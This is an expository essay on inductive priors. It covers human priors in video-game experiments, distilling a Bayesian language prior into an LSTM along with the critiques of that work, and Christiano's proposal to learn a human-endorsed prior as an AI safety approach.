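In the original game, nearly everyone took the key before going to the door. When the key and door were both plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. Misleading pictures, such as coins and ice cream in place of the deadly objects, slowed players more than plain blocks did, so a wrong expectation was worse than no information. Without any of the visual cues, players moved almost at random. Many gave up, so the average time of 20 minutes probably understates the difficulty.

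Dubey and colleagues also report that the most useful expectations seem to be the ones infants acquire first. Infants have a primitive notion of objects by two months and group things by similarity by three to five months. They become quick at recognising particular objects only at around 18 to 24 months. In the game, hiding which things were objects and making similar things look different harmed players' performance more than disguising what the objects were.

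Removing the cues might simply have made the screen harder to read. To check this, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning program, which learns by trial and error, on versions of a smaller game. In that game, changing the look of everything had raised the number of actions people needed from about 3,000 to 6,500, while the program needed about 4 million either way. Removing single cues made no significant difference to the program, except that it needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute the exception to the program's convolutional network, which processes a visual pattern in the same way wherever it appears. The program therefore had one of the human expectations built into its architecture. (The averages come from five successful runs per version, so they leave out any runs that failed.)

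People do so well at the original game partly because other people designed it. The designers, like the players, expect keys to open doors and spikes to kill, so they built a game that fits the human prior. In another game, Dubey and colleagues put a robot and a princess on the screen and hid extra rewards in the empty space. The 30 human players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

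### Distilling a prior into a network

Children learn language from far less data than neural networks usually need. One explanation is that children have strong expectations about what languages are like, which makes language a natural place to try giving a machine a human-like prior. A Bayesian model by Yang and Piantadosi can learn many grammatical patterns from ten or fewer examples, but it is too slow for large amounts of real text. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) tried to transfer such a model's prior to a neural network that can handle real text.

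Their prior covers *formal languages*, each of which is a set of strings defined by a rule. For example, the rule "one or more copies of AB" gives AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. A program builds rules at random from a small set of operations, such as repeating a string or choosing between two, and rules with fewer operations are more probable. The network is an LSTM, an older design than the transformer, trained to predict the next symbol in a string.

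McCoy and Griffiths prepared the network in 25,000 rounds. In each round they drew a language from the prior, made a copy of the network, trained the copy on some strings from that language and tested it on others. They then adjusted the original network's weights so that a fresh copy would learn the language better. This preparation only sets the network's starting weights, and the network still trains on each new task, unlike prior-data fitted networks, whose weights stay fixed.

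The prepared network's scores were close to the Bayesian model's on 56 test languages. A network with the same design but random starting weights needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian model to reach a given score. The Bayesian model took between a minute and seven days to learn a language, and the prepared network took at most five minutes. In *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024) used a similar method to teach networks the preferences that help people learn new concepts from a few examples.

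To test whether the network had acquired the intended preferences, McCoy and Griffiths removed the prior's operation for repeating a string and prepared the network again. It then did much worse on test languages that involve repetition, so the design of the prior affected what the network could learn quickly.

Preparing the network helped less with English. The researchers trained the prepared network on 8.6 million words that parents had spoken to their children. Its *perplexity*, the exponential of its average log loss per word, was 19.66, compared with 19.75 for the unprepared network, a difference of less than 0.005 nats per word. The advantage can be larger when data are scarce. In the preprint of the same work, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) report that with a thirty-second of the text, small networks reached a perplexity of 51.2 when prepared and 57.4 when unprepared, a difference of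 0.11 nats per word.

The prepared networks also handled deeply nested English phrases better, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen". They predicted a sentence more easily when it repeated the previous one. McCoy and Griffiths had credited this to an operation in the prior that copies strings, but the effect remained when they removed that operation. They conclude that the method transfers the intended preferences reliably to languages like those used in the preparation, and less predictably to others. *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, a published comment, denies that the simulations show rapid learning of English.

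### Did the network acquire a prior?

Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, argue that the network received a good starting point but not a prior. The preparation produces a single setting of the weights rather than a distribution over hypotheses. When the network then learns a language, it minimises the ordinary log loss, which does not favour simple rules.

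One could reply that the short training period acts as a prior, because a network that stops training early can reach only functions near its starting point and so in effect favours them. Grant and colleagues had earlier proved a result of this kind for linear regression with a Gaussian prior on the weights. Well and colleagues respond that these conditions don't hold here, and that even if they did, the resulting prior need not be the one McCoy and Griffiths started with.

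Well and colleagues also trained the prepared network for longer than McCoy and Griffiths, who had stopped after 6 to 15 passes through training sets of 10 or 100 strings. When training continued to 55 passes, the loss on new strings rose while the loss on the training strings fell, most clearly for languages with more varied strings. A Bayesian learner wouldn't behave like this, because its posterior depends only on the prior and the data, not on how long the computation runs.

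The network's close match with the Bayesian model also depends partly on the score. The score considers only the 25 most frequent strings of a language, many of which usually occur in the training data. In one language, for example, each string is $n$ As followed by $n$ Bs. After training on 1,000 strings, the longest with $n$ = 16, the network had a perfect score. But the longest string it could end correctly had $n$ = 38, and it ended longer ones too early. The Bayesian model had found the rule, which works for every $n$.

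The network's failure on strings with $n$ above 38 hardly affects its average performance on this language, because such strings turn up about once in five million. Its average loss was 0.306 nats per symbol, compared with the ideal 0.273, and these strings can account for almost none of that gap. The failure matters more to someone who wants the network to continue a pattern as a person would, since a person who understood the rule would apply it to any length.

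After only ten training strings, none with $n$ above 4, the longest string the network ended correctly had $n$ = 51. After 100,000 strings, the longest had $n$ = 45. So the network seems to have started out with an imperfect ability to count that more data did not fix. This fits *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz, 2025), which reports that this kind of preparation gives networks reusable mechanisms such as counters, but no general preference for simple rules. In its experiments, preparation on a single well-chosen language could help as much as preparation on 5,000.

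The network acquired a useful inductive bias, since it learns these languages from fewer examples than an identical network with random weights. But guarantees for the Bayesian model don't carry over to the network, because there is no good evidence that the network and the model have the same prior.

### Searching for assumptions that people find plausible

McCoy and Griffiths could write their prior down as a program, but nobody can do that for everything people expect about the world. Paul Christiano argues in *Better priors as a safety problem* that fitting a neural network in effect uses the wrong prior, so networks need more data and generalise in ways people don't endorse. His *Learning the prior* (2020) proposes using human judgement directly. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, discussed this proposal under the name *imitative generalisation* in an interview with Filan (2021).

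The idea is to search for a guide, written so that people can understand it, which contains the background assumptions needed for a task. For photographs of dogs, it might describe what each breed looks like. A good guide $z$ has a high value of

$$\ln P_H(z) + \sum_i \ln P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z).$$

Here $P_H(z)$ is how plausible people find the guide, and $P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z)$ is the probability that someone using the guide would assign to the known label $y_i$ of photograph $x_i$. This is Bayes's rule with people supplying both the prior and the likelihood. Once the search has found the best guide, people use it to label a sample of new photographs, and a network learns to imitate their labelling.

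The search would need far more judgements than people could give, so networks imitate people's judgements too. But each network only has to do this on the kind of case it was trained on. People get from the old photographs to the new ones by following the guide, so that step doesn't depend on a network's prior.

In the husky example, one guide describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. Another states that a photograph shows a husky if its lower half is white. If both fit the training photographs equally well but people find the first guide 10,000 times more plausible, it leads by ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats. Suppose there were also 14 blurred photographs for which the first guide left people undecided between two breeds, while the second gave the right label with certainty. The second would gain 14 ln 2, or 9.7 nats, and overtake the first. So the human prior can settle a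 tie or outweigh a small difference in fit, but it can't guarantee a sensible answer when the data favour an odd one.

A guide to dog breeds is short enough to read, but Christiano's proposal is meant for systems that know much more than people do, and a guide containing all that knowledge might be too long for anyone to judge. Small errors in people's ratings would also add up. If a guide makes 10,000 separate claims and people rate each one just 1% too probable, its total score is about 100 nats too high, which is as much as 144 of the blurred photographs would contribute. The claims may also depend on one another, in which case people can't judge the guide by rating each claim separately.

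Supporters suggest asking people only which of two guides is more plausible, and letting AI systems help them examine a long guide piece by piece. Some knowledge may be hard to put into words. The guide could then be a neural network with notes on what its parts detect, but the notes might be wrong. If a part that detects snow were labelled "husky detector", the guide would fit the training photographs just as well. People would have to notice that this part responds to the background and not to ears or fur.

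The search makes errors of judgement more harmful because it looks for the guide with the highest score, and so tends to find guides that the imitating networks overrate. Collecting new human judgements on those guides and retraining the networks would correct mistakes in the imitation, but not mistakes in the human judgements.

People do make such mistakes. They also disagree with one another, so somebody has to decide whose judgements the formula's single $P_H$ represents. In Dubey and colleagues' game with hidden rewards, a guide identifying the princess as the goal would seem highly plausible and would fit the records of all the human players, since none of them explored the empty space. The search would therefore favour the assumption that made the players miss most of the reward. *Notes on Learning the Prior* treats Christiano's idea as an instructive exercise, not a complete plan.

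Checking the results only partly makes up for these weaknesses. If people checked 1,000 randomly chosen answers and found no mistakes, they could be 95% confident that the error rate on cases from the same source was below 0.3%, but this bound would not apply to cases from a different source. Two guides can agree on every case that people can check and still differ on the questions people wanted the machine to help with.
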